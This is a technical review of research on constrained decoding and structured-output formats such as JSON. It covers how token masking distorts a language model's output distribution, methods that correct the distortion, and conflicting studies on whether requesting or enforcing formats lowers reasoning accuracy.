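The binary example is consistent with the theorem. The mask blocks nothing on the way to 10110, so Z* is 1 and its probability stays at 1/32. The mask blocks half the probability at four steps on the way to 00000, so Z* is 1/16 and its probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. No valid string becomes less likely than in one unconstrained draw, because the extra probability comes from the invalid strings.

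Redrawing until the output is valid is a stronger baseline. It produces the correct answer with probability P(Y*) / V, where V is the total probability of all valid outputs, here 17/32. Masking therefore does better than redrawing if Z* is smaller than V and worse if Z* is larger. If the correct answer is 10110, masking produces it 3.1% of the time and redrawing 5.9%. Redrawing takes more computation because it needs 1/V attempts on average, or about 1.9 here.

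### When the assumptions fail

The theorem holds the reasoning fixed, so it covers a mask that applies only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases for a mask that also applies to the reasoning. A mask that excludes every correct combination of reasoning and answer reduces accuracy to zero. A mask that allows only correct combinations makes the model always correct, but building one would require knowing the answers. Real masks usually exclude some good reasoning and some bad, so they could raise or lower accuracy. The expressivity theorem in *CRANE* (2025) concerns a more restrictive situation, in which the grammar allows no reasoning.

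The theorem also counts an answer outside the format as wrong, although a lenient reader might accept it. Suppose a model solves a problem in prose 80% of the time and gets 90% of those answers right. The rest of the time it writes a JSON record immediately and gets half of them right. A mask that requires JSON from the first token makes it write the record every time. If a strict parser reads the output, the mask raises accuracy from 10% to 50%, because the prose answers never counted. If the reader can also find answers in prose, the mask lowers accuracy from 82% to 50%.

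Markdown fences raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a program would strip the fence and use the record inside, a mask that blocks backticks removes outputs the program could have used. Nguyen and colleagues count fenced records as failures and recommend that developers who want to accept them write a schema that allows them.

A constraint that excludes good answers can lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked both words, allowing only ten alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points lower than without this constraint, even though the alternatives counted as correct.

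Li and colleagues used a type checker to mask TypeScript programs. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, StarCoder2's success rate under greedy decoding fell from 56.67% to 52.05%. The mask should have left correct programs unchanged, so the researchers attribute the loss to limitations of the checker.

### Tests on eleven open models

Nguyen and colleagues tested masking on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave ten of the models problems to solve and used the largest, Qwen3-32B, only to convert free-form answers into the required format. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics, and joining the last letters of four or eight names.

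The models reasoned inside a JSON record, in a separate first call, or freely at the start of a single reply. In the single-reply version, the mask switched on when the model would otherwise have ended its reply. The researchers compared two levels of masking: a format mask, which allowed any text as the answer, and a validity mask, which also restricted the answer using known facts, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

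Using both masks raised accuracy in 82 of 85 comparisons on school mathematics and the two letter tasks. It made no difference in the other three, where accuracy was at or near zero.

This result is partly a mathematical necessity. These runs used greedy decoding, and if a free reply is already valid, its most probable token is allowed at every step. A mask that applies from the first token therefore leaves that reply unchanged, and under strict scoring an invalid reply was already wrong. What the experiments add is the size of the gains. For four-name problems with free reasoning at the start of the reply, they included:

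| Model | No mask | Format mask | Format and validity masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format mask alone added at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3.5-2B, which often failed to produce a readable record without a mask.

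Validity masks helped more because they added information. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a but answered "oya". A mask requiring four letters changed the answer to "oyaa". On school mathematics, the gain came mainly from writing 28 instead of 28.00, though a less strict scorer would have accepted 28.00.

The largest gains came from models that rarely produced parseable JSON without masking. When Gemma2-9B reasoned inside the JSON record, masking raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%, because only 0.2% of its unmasked replies parsed. Common failures included code fences and prose solutions followed by a record, so a lenient parser might have recovered many of the same answers.

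On eight-name problems, the format mask raised the share of Llama3-8B's replies that parsed as JSON from 0% to 100%, but accuracy reached only 2.4% even with the validity mask. The model got 28.7% right when it reasoned freely before the mask switched on. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt rather than the mask.

They also tried forcing the reasoning to start with "Let's think step by step". Scores on school mathematics changed by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 81.9% to 84.3% and Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%, although scores also varied by several points between runs. These mixed results are consistent with the theory, which makes no general prediction for masks on reasoning.

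### The size of the distortion in practice

Measuring the distortion exactly requires the probability of every valid output, so it is practical only when the set of valid outputs is small. Nie and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-8B on five JSON schemas with 3 to 2,000 valid records. They used the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the binary example, this distance is 0.44.

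| Valid records | Distance | Example of the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.188 | The status "error" gets about 27% instead of 9% |
| 4 | 0.421 | Records of type "b" get 43.8% instead of 1.7% |
| 18 | 0.174 | Probability moves between the values of several fields |
| 24 | 0.681 | The most likely record changes |
| 2,000 | 0.244 | One record with the code 000 gets 12.1% instead of 1.0% |

These discrepancies are large for such simple schemas. A program that used the status field to estimate the error rate would get three times the rate implied by the model's own probabilities. However, each schema allowed only one spelling of each record, so the figures may not apply to schemas with optional whitespace or free text.

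The distance reached 0.996 for short strings of nested brackets, an extreme case because Qwen3-8B would almost never have written a valid string without the mask. The distortion was small for a simple pattern of letters that the model could finish in many ways.

For larger grammars, researchers must estimate the distortion from samples. A common measure is the KL divergence, the average of log(target probability / actual probability) over outputs drawn from the target distribution. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.47 for masking in the binary example. Özgü and colleagues report values for masking from 0.006 to 0.522 on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, and from 0.060 to 0.418 on four SQL database queries. They compared probabilities only over valid outputs that appeared in 1,000 unconstrained draws. Their values therefore leave out any probability that masking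 moves to outputs the model would almost never write, such as `matrix_power` in the PyTorch example.

### Correcting the distortion

Redrawing until the output is valid removes the distortion completely but can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for a database program. Only 2 of 500 files drawn without constraints were valid, so each valid file would take about 250 attempts.

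Park and colleagues' method, adaptive sampling (ASAp), estimates Φ from earlier outputs. Like masking, it starts by treating Φ as 1 for every allowed token. After each output, it lowers the estimates wherever the mask removed probability. In the binary example, generating 00000 once is enough to correct the estimate of Φ(0) to 1/16, and later strings start with 0 at the correct rate of 1/17. Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp may need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the database files, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the target distribution than samples produced by masking.

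Their own method is a Markov chain, which repeatedly revises a valid output. Each step works as follows:

1. Keep part of the current output, or none of it.
2. Write a new ending with masking.
3. Accept or reject the new version, using a probability that corrects for the mask's bias.

If the chain rewrites the whole output each time, the acceptance probability simplifies to Z(new) / Z(current), capped at 1. Here Z is the product of the allowed shares along the output, as in the theorem. In the binary example, the chain always accepts a move from 00000 to 10110 but accepts the reverse move only with probability 1/16. In the long run, this gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17.

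After ten steps, the KL divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking, depending on how much of the output each step rewrote. Rewriting all of it worked best. The drawback is that each step needs another round of generation.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the outputs as starting points for automated software testing. With outputs from the best chain, the tester ran 33.70% of the code branches in SQLite, a database program, compared with 28.26% for masking and 29.91% for ASAp. That chain was not the one closest to the target distribution, so removing the distortion may not fully explain the gain.

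SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, learns an estimate of Φ in advance. For each grammar, the researchers let the model write 1,000 outputs without a mask and recorded which ones were valid. They then trained a small predictor on the next token and on information that the masking software already tracks about its position in the grammar. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the predicted Φ and rescales. The averages over the 14 binary-number grammars, using Mistral-7B, were:

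| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

The logistic version was faster than masking, probably because it avoided some unnecessarily long outputs. It was also closer to the target on 12 of the 14 grammars. The SQL results were mixed, and masking beat both versions shown in the table on the only query that joined two tables. SHIM needs enough valid examples to learn from. If only 0.4% of free draws are valid, as with the database files, 1,000 draws will contain about four valid examples.

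AdapTrack, from Li and colleagues, backtracks to correct earlier choices. When the mask blocks a large share of probability, it recalculates how likely the preceding tokens should have been. In the PyTorch example, blocking `rank` lowers the correct probability of `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise replaces it and continues from there.

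The researchers tested this on 419 functions from an old version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that have longer names in the new version. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the right new name 7.16% of the time without a mask, 18.38% with masking and 54.89% with AdapTrack. Masking beat a single unconstrained answer, as the theorem predicts, but missed many answers that AdapTrack got right. On 1,000 real code files, AdapTrack's gain over masking was smaller, from 35.60% to 49.30%. AdapTrack needed about 20% more model calls than masking for the old names and 50 to 60% more for the new ones.

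Another approach develops several outputs in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, added a small statistical model that estimates how likely each unfinished output is to end validly. With a single output, Llama-3.1-8B got 59.8% of SQL queries right using ordinary masking and 56.2% using the added model. With eight parallel outputs, accuracy was 67.2% without the added model and 69.1% with it, so most of the improvement came from running more outputs. On function calls, generation with the added model took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for masking.

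Dang and colleagues also addressed outputs that masking leaves unfinished. With a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking satisfied the JSON constraint about 95% of the time, because some records were incomplete at the limit. A mask that also blocked tokens that would make it impossible to finish the record within the limit raised this to 100% and slowed generation by a factor of only 1.10.

When a schema allows only a limited set of records, software can calculate Φ exactly by working backwards from the finished records. Nie and colleagues did this for the four smallest schemas in a system that speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens and a larger one check them. The average total variation distance fell from 0.350 to 0.017, and speed fell from 91.7 to 81.1 tokens per second.

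## Experiments on whether structured output costs accuracy

If the prompt stays the same, masking invalid tokens cannot make the correct valid answer less likely than it was in a single unconstrained sample. But a developer who wants JSON normally has to ask for it, and the request may itself change how well the model solves the problem. Published estimates of the combined loss of accuracy from masking and the request range from below zero (a gain) to more than 60 percentage points, and two studies from 2026 differ by more than 35 points on the same model.

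### The 2024 study that started the dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with three levels of restriction. In the loosest, the model answered freely and a second call converted the answer into the required format. In the second, the model was instructed to reply in JSON, XML or YAML with a given schema. The strictest was JSON mode. The schemas had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

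The researchers used nine prompt wordings per task and had a second model extract the final answers. They tested five models, all now obsolete. Three of them had these average accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
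| Joining last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Medical diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions hurt reasoning and that stricter ones generally hurt it more. But the restrictions often helped on classification tasks. In the diagnosis task, where the model must choose one of 49 diseases, Gemini's accuracy doubled in JSON mode. The researchers suggest that a restricted answer space prevents errors in selecting an answer, while free text introduces distractions and parsing errors.

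The scores near zero on the letter task have a simpler explanation than the strictness of JSON. Given the names Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen, a model in JSON mode might write:

```json
{"answer": "nrdn", "reason": "The last letters are n, r, d and n."}
```

A parser accepts the answer and reasoning fields in either order, but a model writes from left to right, so reasoning that follows the answer can't improve it. When Tam and colleagues inspected GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies on this task, every one put the answer first. The comparison with free text was therefore largely a comparison between reasoning before answering and not doing so, a difference that could occur in any format.

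Field order doesn't explain the losses under a plain instruction. Tam and colleagues also ruled out parsing errors as the main cause. Their main example is Llama 3 8B on the letter task, where only 0.148% of JSON replies failed to parse, or two of 1,350 (150 questions with nine prompts each). Yet they report a gap of 38.15 points between JSON and free text. The averages in the table above give a gap of about 42 points.

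Parsing failures could account for other drops in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on school mathematics when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and 60% of those replies failed to parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without a schema, the score returned to 87.0%. Removing the schema also raised GPT-3.5's score, from 49.3% to 74.7%, although almost all its replies had parsed with the schema. The prescribed fields seem to have lowered accuracy more than JSON itself did.

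A later test in the same study weakens the claim that stricter formats lower accuracy. OpenAI's schema-enforced output is stricter than JSON mode, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher with it on all three reasoning tasks. On school mathematics, the model scored 91.7% with the enforced schema, 87.0% in JSON mode and 94.6% in free text. On the letter task, it scored 3 points higher with the enforced schema than in free text.

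### A reply from a company that sells constrained decoding

In November 2024, Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of the company .txt (also written dottxt). The company has a commercial interest in the question because it offers developers an interface that constrains output to a schema. Kurt released the code for the reruns, so others can check them.

Kurt's most damaging finding is that one of the JSON-mode prompts for the letter task required Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields, while the free-text prompt spelled out the form of the answer. Kurt also reanalysed some of the recorded free-text replies with different parsers. A strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, the second model in 57%, and a handful of looser patterns in 61%. Much of the free-text score therefore depended on a lenient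 parser, which most programs don't have.

Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B again with a better prompt, which showed the schema and a worked example with four names. The results for the letter task were:

| Prompt | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 66% | 68% |
| JSON | 73% | 77% |

With the mask, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on school mathematics and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects. Kurt calls this a clear answer to whether structured generation hurts performance, but the results cover only masking, and the gains are modest. The four-point gain on the letter task amounts to about six of 150 questions, which could be chance. The mask also required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones.

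The reruns are weaker evidence on whether requesting JSON is harmful. Without a mask, JSON scored 7 points higher than free text, but the JSON prompt also had a new task description and the model's proper chat layout. Kurt had criticised Tam and colleagues for comparing unlike prompts, and this comparison has the same flaw.

### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues designed their study to separate the two effects. They tested ten models on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing tasks. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents. Prompts that requested a format added a grammar, two worked examples or both to the task, and the researchers ran each of these prompts with and without a mask. The schema was again a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

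They gave credit for a correct answer even if it didn't follow the format. The figures below are averages over the three reasoning tasks and the available formats. A negative change means the format made the model less accurate.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change, request only | Change, request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
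| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open models (the first six rows), the researchers compared structured with free-form answers question by question. Six models, three tasks, four formats and two decoder settings make 144 comparisons. The format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of them and significantly raised it in four. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or four gains in 144 tests, so it can explain the gains but not the 72 losses. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the losses, the puzzles for 26 and the science questions for six. No format was consistently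 the worst.

Most of the accuracy loss occurred before the mask was applied. When the prompt included a grammar and examples, requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and applying the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone, and three showed it only with the mask.

Masking had a small effect on average but a large one in some cases. For mathematics in JSON, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points with the request alone and 11.0 with the mask. SmolLM3 3B's loss rose from 11.9 to 22.8 points. Some grammars also restricted the content. The XML grammar barred < and > from the reasoning and the answer, although a model may need them to write an inequality. With masking in XML, five of the six models lost another 4 to 8 points on mathematics, perhaps partly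 because of this ban.

These results don't contradict the theorem that masking does no harm, because Lee and colleagues masked the reasoning as well as the answer and counted correct answers even when a parser couldn't read them. Masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. If valid and invalid replies were equally likely to be correct, the share that were both valid and correct would have risen from about 32% to 51%, a large gain for a developer whose parser rejects invalid replies.

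GPT-5.4 nano is an extreme case of harm from masking. On mathematics, it lost 59.4 points with an XML mask and 28.7 with a LaTeX mask, but gained 2.2 with a JSON mask. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would proceed by algebra, and its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With the same XML prompt and mask, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output only in JSON.

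Verma (2026) argues the opposite in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. There may be no general answer, because in the same study by Lee and colleagues, some models lost accuracy mostly from the request, one lost it only from the mask, and two lost none from either.

### Why a request for a format might hurt

Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of structured and free-form answers to the same question. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of the pairs. The models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the answer much shorter or much longer. At the extremes, more than 40% of the answers that had been right in free form became wrong. The pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

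So a format request may lead a model to shorten its reasoning. The evidence is a correlation, and hard questions could produce part of it, because their answers vary more in both length and correctness. The researchers also took only one sample per question at temperature 1, and two free-form runs at that temperature would also disagree on some questions.

The few gains in accuracy fit the same idea and show that a format can help or hurt depending on what the model would have done without it. In free form, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron tended to start its free-form answers by filling in a table before thinking the puzzle through, while JSON made it reason in order. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also improved on the puzzles, and a manual check of 100 cases per model found mostly genuine reasoning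 errors in the free-form answers.

The estimated loss also depends on how researchers extract answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced pattern matching with a judge model, the average loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from the scoring.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If a model loses accuracy because it reasons and formats at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In two-step generation, the first call contained only the task, and the second converted the answer. With thinking switched on, the model reasoned in a separate section before writing the structured reply, although the prompt requested the format from the start. The results for mathematics, rounded to whole points, were:

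| Model | Free-form | Change, one call | Change, two calls | Free-form with thinking | Change, one call with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | −7 | +2 | 93.7% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −8 | −1 | 91.9% | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −5 | +3 | 91.9% | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −7 | +1 | 89.7% | 0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −10 | 0 | 89.0% | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −6 | +1 | 91.6% | 0 |

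Across the three reasoning tasks, two-step generation significantly improved on a single structured call in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in two. Thinking improved results in 43 comparisons and had a larger average gain (9.2 points against 6.8), but it was less dependable, with worse results in 11.

On the science questions, the second call more than recovered the accuracy lost to the format, exceeding free-form accuracy by 7 points for Qwen3 8B and 8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B. Converting the first answer could not produce this gain by itself, so the second call must sometimes have supplied an answer that the first had left out or stated unclearly, or corrected a wrong one.

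The last column needs similar care, because it compares structured and free-form answers with thinking on for both. Turning thinking on lowered OLMo 3.1 32B's free-form accuracy on the science questions from 53.7% to 42.9%. Its structured answers scored about 2 points higher than that, so the accuracy loss from the format disappeared even though the model had become less accurate. The limit of 8,192 output tokens probably contributed to the drop, since long reasoning can use up the limit before the model states an answer.

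On writing tasks, requesting LaTeX lowered the quality scores that a judge model gave the five tested models by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The scores fell by similar amounts when the researchers stripped out the markup before judging, so the drop came from the prose rather than the formatting. Using two calls reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7.0 points. Thinking did not help, as a single call with thinking still lost 6.5 to 18.6 points.

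### Long schemas, hard problems and short limits

Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy when asked for structured output in these tests. In *Capacity, Not Format* (June 2026), Hengxin Fan argues that such models seem unaffected only because the tests are too easy or the schemas too light, and that a format reduces accuracy when a model has little capacity to spare.

Fan tested four closed models on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics set. The free-form prompt was 82 characters long, and the JSON prompt was 1,774. The JSON prompt required a restatement of the problem, lists of known and unknown values, a strategy, detailed steps, a verification and, at the end, the answer. Because it required much more than a change of format, Fan added a control prompt for the same analysis in ordinary prose.

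| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36.2 points, 8.0 from the extra analysis and 28.2 from the switch from prose to JSON. The control that separates these two effects is an advance on the earlier comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of editing text inside images, also matched its prompts and found a much smaller loss. Four models scored an average of 0.038 lower in JSON than in free form on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-4o losing the most and Claude the least. Markdown did not lower scores on average.

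Matching the request doesn't match the length of the reply, however, and Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens. Haiku reached the limit on 49% of the problems when it used the long schema, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. The answer was the last field, so a reply that ran out of tokens never got to it. The scoring program then took the last number in the text, which would usually be an intermediate result. This is also why Fan can report that every reply yielded an answer. Raising the limit recovered most of the loss:

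| Haiku's reply | Token limit | Share reaching the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Long JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Long JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Long JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

A token limit can greatly change a model's score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same school mathematics problems under different limits, and it scored 0.08% with 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024.

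The long schema evidently interfered with GPT-4o-mini's ability to solve the problem. Truncation does not explain the result for this model, since none of its replies reached the limit and it still scored only 36% with 8,192 tokens.

Fan next varied the schema. The minimal schema had only an answer field, the light one added a reasoning field, and the medium one had fields for an approach and a list of steps.

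| Model | Free-form | Minimal | Light | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

With the light schema, no model lost as much as a point of accuracy. The weaker models lost more with the longer schemas, but Fan changed prompt length, the number of fields and nesting together, so the table doesn't show which mattered.

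The minimal schema instead hurt GPT-4o by leaving no room for reasoning. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found the same effect in models with under 3 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. As a result, 88.9% of the replies were valid records with a wrong answer, which a parser would accept.

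Fan's 93% score for Sonnet with the long schema is doubtful. In repeat runs Sonnet scored 60% and 63% with that schema, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. Fan may be right, but the claim that strong models keep their accuracy with long schemas depends heavily on Sonnet, and its later scores are similar to Haiku's.

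Spare capacity is also an imprecise concept. Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate in free form, so their accuracy can't show which had more of it. Fan points instead to the length of their solutions. On 77 problems that both solved, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. A model that writes seven times as much will reach a token limit sooner, which explains most of the effect for Haiku without reference to capacity.

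### JSON mode, function calls and a frontier model

Developers often use a provider's own tools instead of writing a schema into the prompt. Fan compared these options for GPT-4o-mini on the same hard problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Compulsory function call | 10% | 328 |

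The 9-point loss in JSON mode could be chance in a sample of 100, but the collapse under a compulsory function call is too large for that. The model wrote only the function's inputs, with no reasoning before them, so it again lost accuracy by answering immediately. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini used it in eight cases out of 100 and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote out its reasoning and called the function in the same reply, and also scored 57%, about the same as in free form. Fan did not test decoders that enforce a full schema, so the study does not show how much masking affects accuracy.

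Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The model solved 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems, or 5.3 points. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

On 198 graduate science questions, Opus lost 4.0 points, which was not significant either. Fan gets a significant result by combining the two sets, but decided to combine them after the results were in. The result is no longer significant when a third benchmark is added, made up of 500 very hard problems on which the difference was 0.2 points. With extended thinking, Opus scored 94.7% in JSON on AIME, and the gap shrank to 2.3 points. A small loss of accuracy is plausible for this model, but seven problems are weak evidence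 for it.

### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan and colleagues (2025; conference version 2026) reached a more reassuring result, finding no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They had GPT-4o answer questions from eight datasets in free text, JSON, XML and YAML. The prompts differed as little as possible, and each asked for reasoning and then an answer. They repeated the comparison with several personas in the system prompt and combined the results so that no single wording could decide the outcome.

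The 48 classifications cover only 24 comparisons, of eight datasets in three formats, because the researchers classified each comparison at significance levels of both 5% and 10%. The format had a significant effect in two of the 24 at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% level, where chance would produce about two. One of the two effects at the 5% level was a gain in accuracy, from 94.0% to 97.7% for joining letters in YAML.

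GPT-4o showed little sign of losing accuracy with structured output in these tests, but the tests could have missed a loss. It scored at least 94% in free text on three of the datasets, which leaves little room to detect a difference. On a set of questions about computer operations, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, but even this 8-point change was not statistically significant, so the lack of a significant effect there is weak evidence that format makes no difference.

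Yuan and colleagues' finding agrees with Fan's more closely than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Yuan and colleagues used a schema with two fields, and GPT-4o lost no accuracy with Fan's light schema either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was insensitive to the format throughout. Small models were more sensitive, with an effect in seven of 24 classifications, and on some tasks fewer than half of their replies followed the format.

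### Claude Haiku 4.5 in two studies

The sharpest disagreement concerns Haiku 4.5 on competition mathematics. It gained a point from JSON in one study and lost 36 in the other.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy in JSON, no mask | 92.9% | 52.5% |
| Schema | two fields | seven groups of fields, all compulsory |
| Problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 from the hardest level |
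| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Scoring | a language model as judge | exact match with a number |

Fan's experiments test most of these differences. With the light schema, which is close to the one Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 90.3% on the hard problems, against 86.0% in free form, so difficulty alone does not cause the loss. With the long schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the loss shrank to 4.7 points, so the shorter limit had caused most of it. On school mathematics, Haiku scored 96% both with and without the long schema, so a long schema does no harm when the solutions are short enough.

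The large loss therefore occurred only when a long schema, hard problems and a short limit were combined. Fan's results predict roughly what Lee and colleagues found under the conditions they chose.

Some differences between the two studies remain untested. Lee and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Fan used 0 and 0.3. Their judge could recognise a right answer in an unusual form, which Fan's number matching could not. The scoring rule can greatly affect measured accuracy. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same replies and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. Neither study ran Fan's long schema on Lee and colleagues' 500 problems, a test that would show whether the remaining loss of 4.7 points is real.

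### Newer models

Studies from the second half of 2026 are mostly consistent with these results. Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of four names, using masks that enforced both the format and a four-letter answer. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON record and 91.6% when it reasoned freely and a second call wrote the record. The figures for Qwen3.5-4B were 71.6% and 88.8%. The older Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned inside the record, averaging 78.4% compared with 73.5%.

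The averages for the two Qwen3.5 models combine very uneven results. Their scores inside the record had a standard deviation of 27 to 28 points across three wordings of the task, so the models probably did well with some wordings and failed with another. A developer who tries only one prompt could find that the format lowers accuracy a lot or not at all.

*Prove What You Can* (2026) tested five inexpensive models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3, on problems in formal logic. Its schema had many fields, but each part began with free-text reasoning. Accuracy with this schema was within 0.1 points of that of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The step-by-step answers also used a schema, with two fields, so the result suggests that a detailed schema need not reduce accuracy more than a simple one if the reasoning comes first.

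For the newest models, researchers have mostly measured compliance with the required format. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of laboratory procedures with 1,490 attempts per model, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models never broke the format. Kimi K3 broke it in 4.2% of its attempts and GLM 5.2 in 12.1%, and each of those replies scored zero. The benchmark had no free-form condition, so the results don't show whether the format lowered accuracy, even for the models that always complied. Parikh compared plain and JSON replies from 44 models, including Claude Fable 5, but the questions had no wrong answers. None of these studies compares the accuracy of free-form and structured answers on a frontier model released since the summer of 2026.

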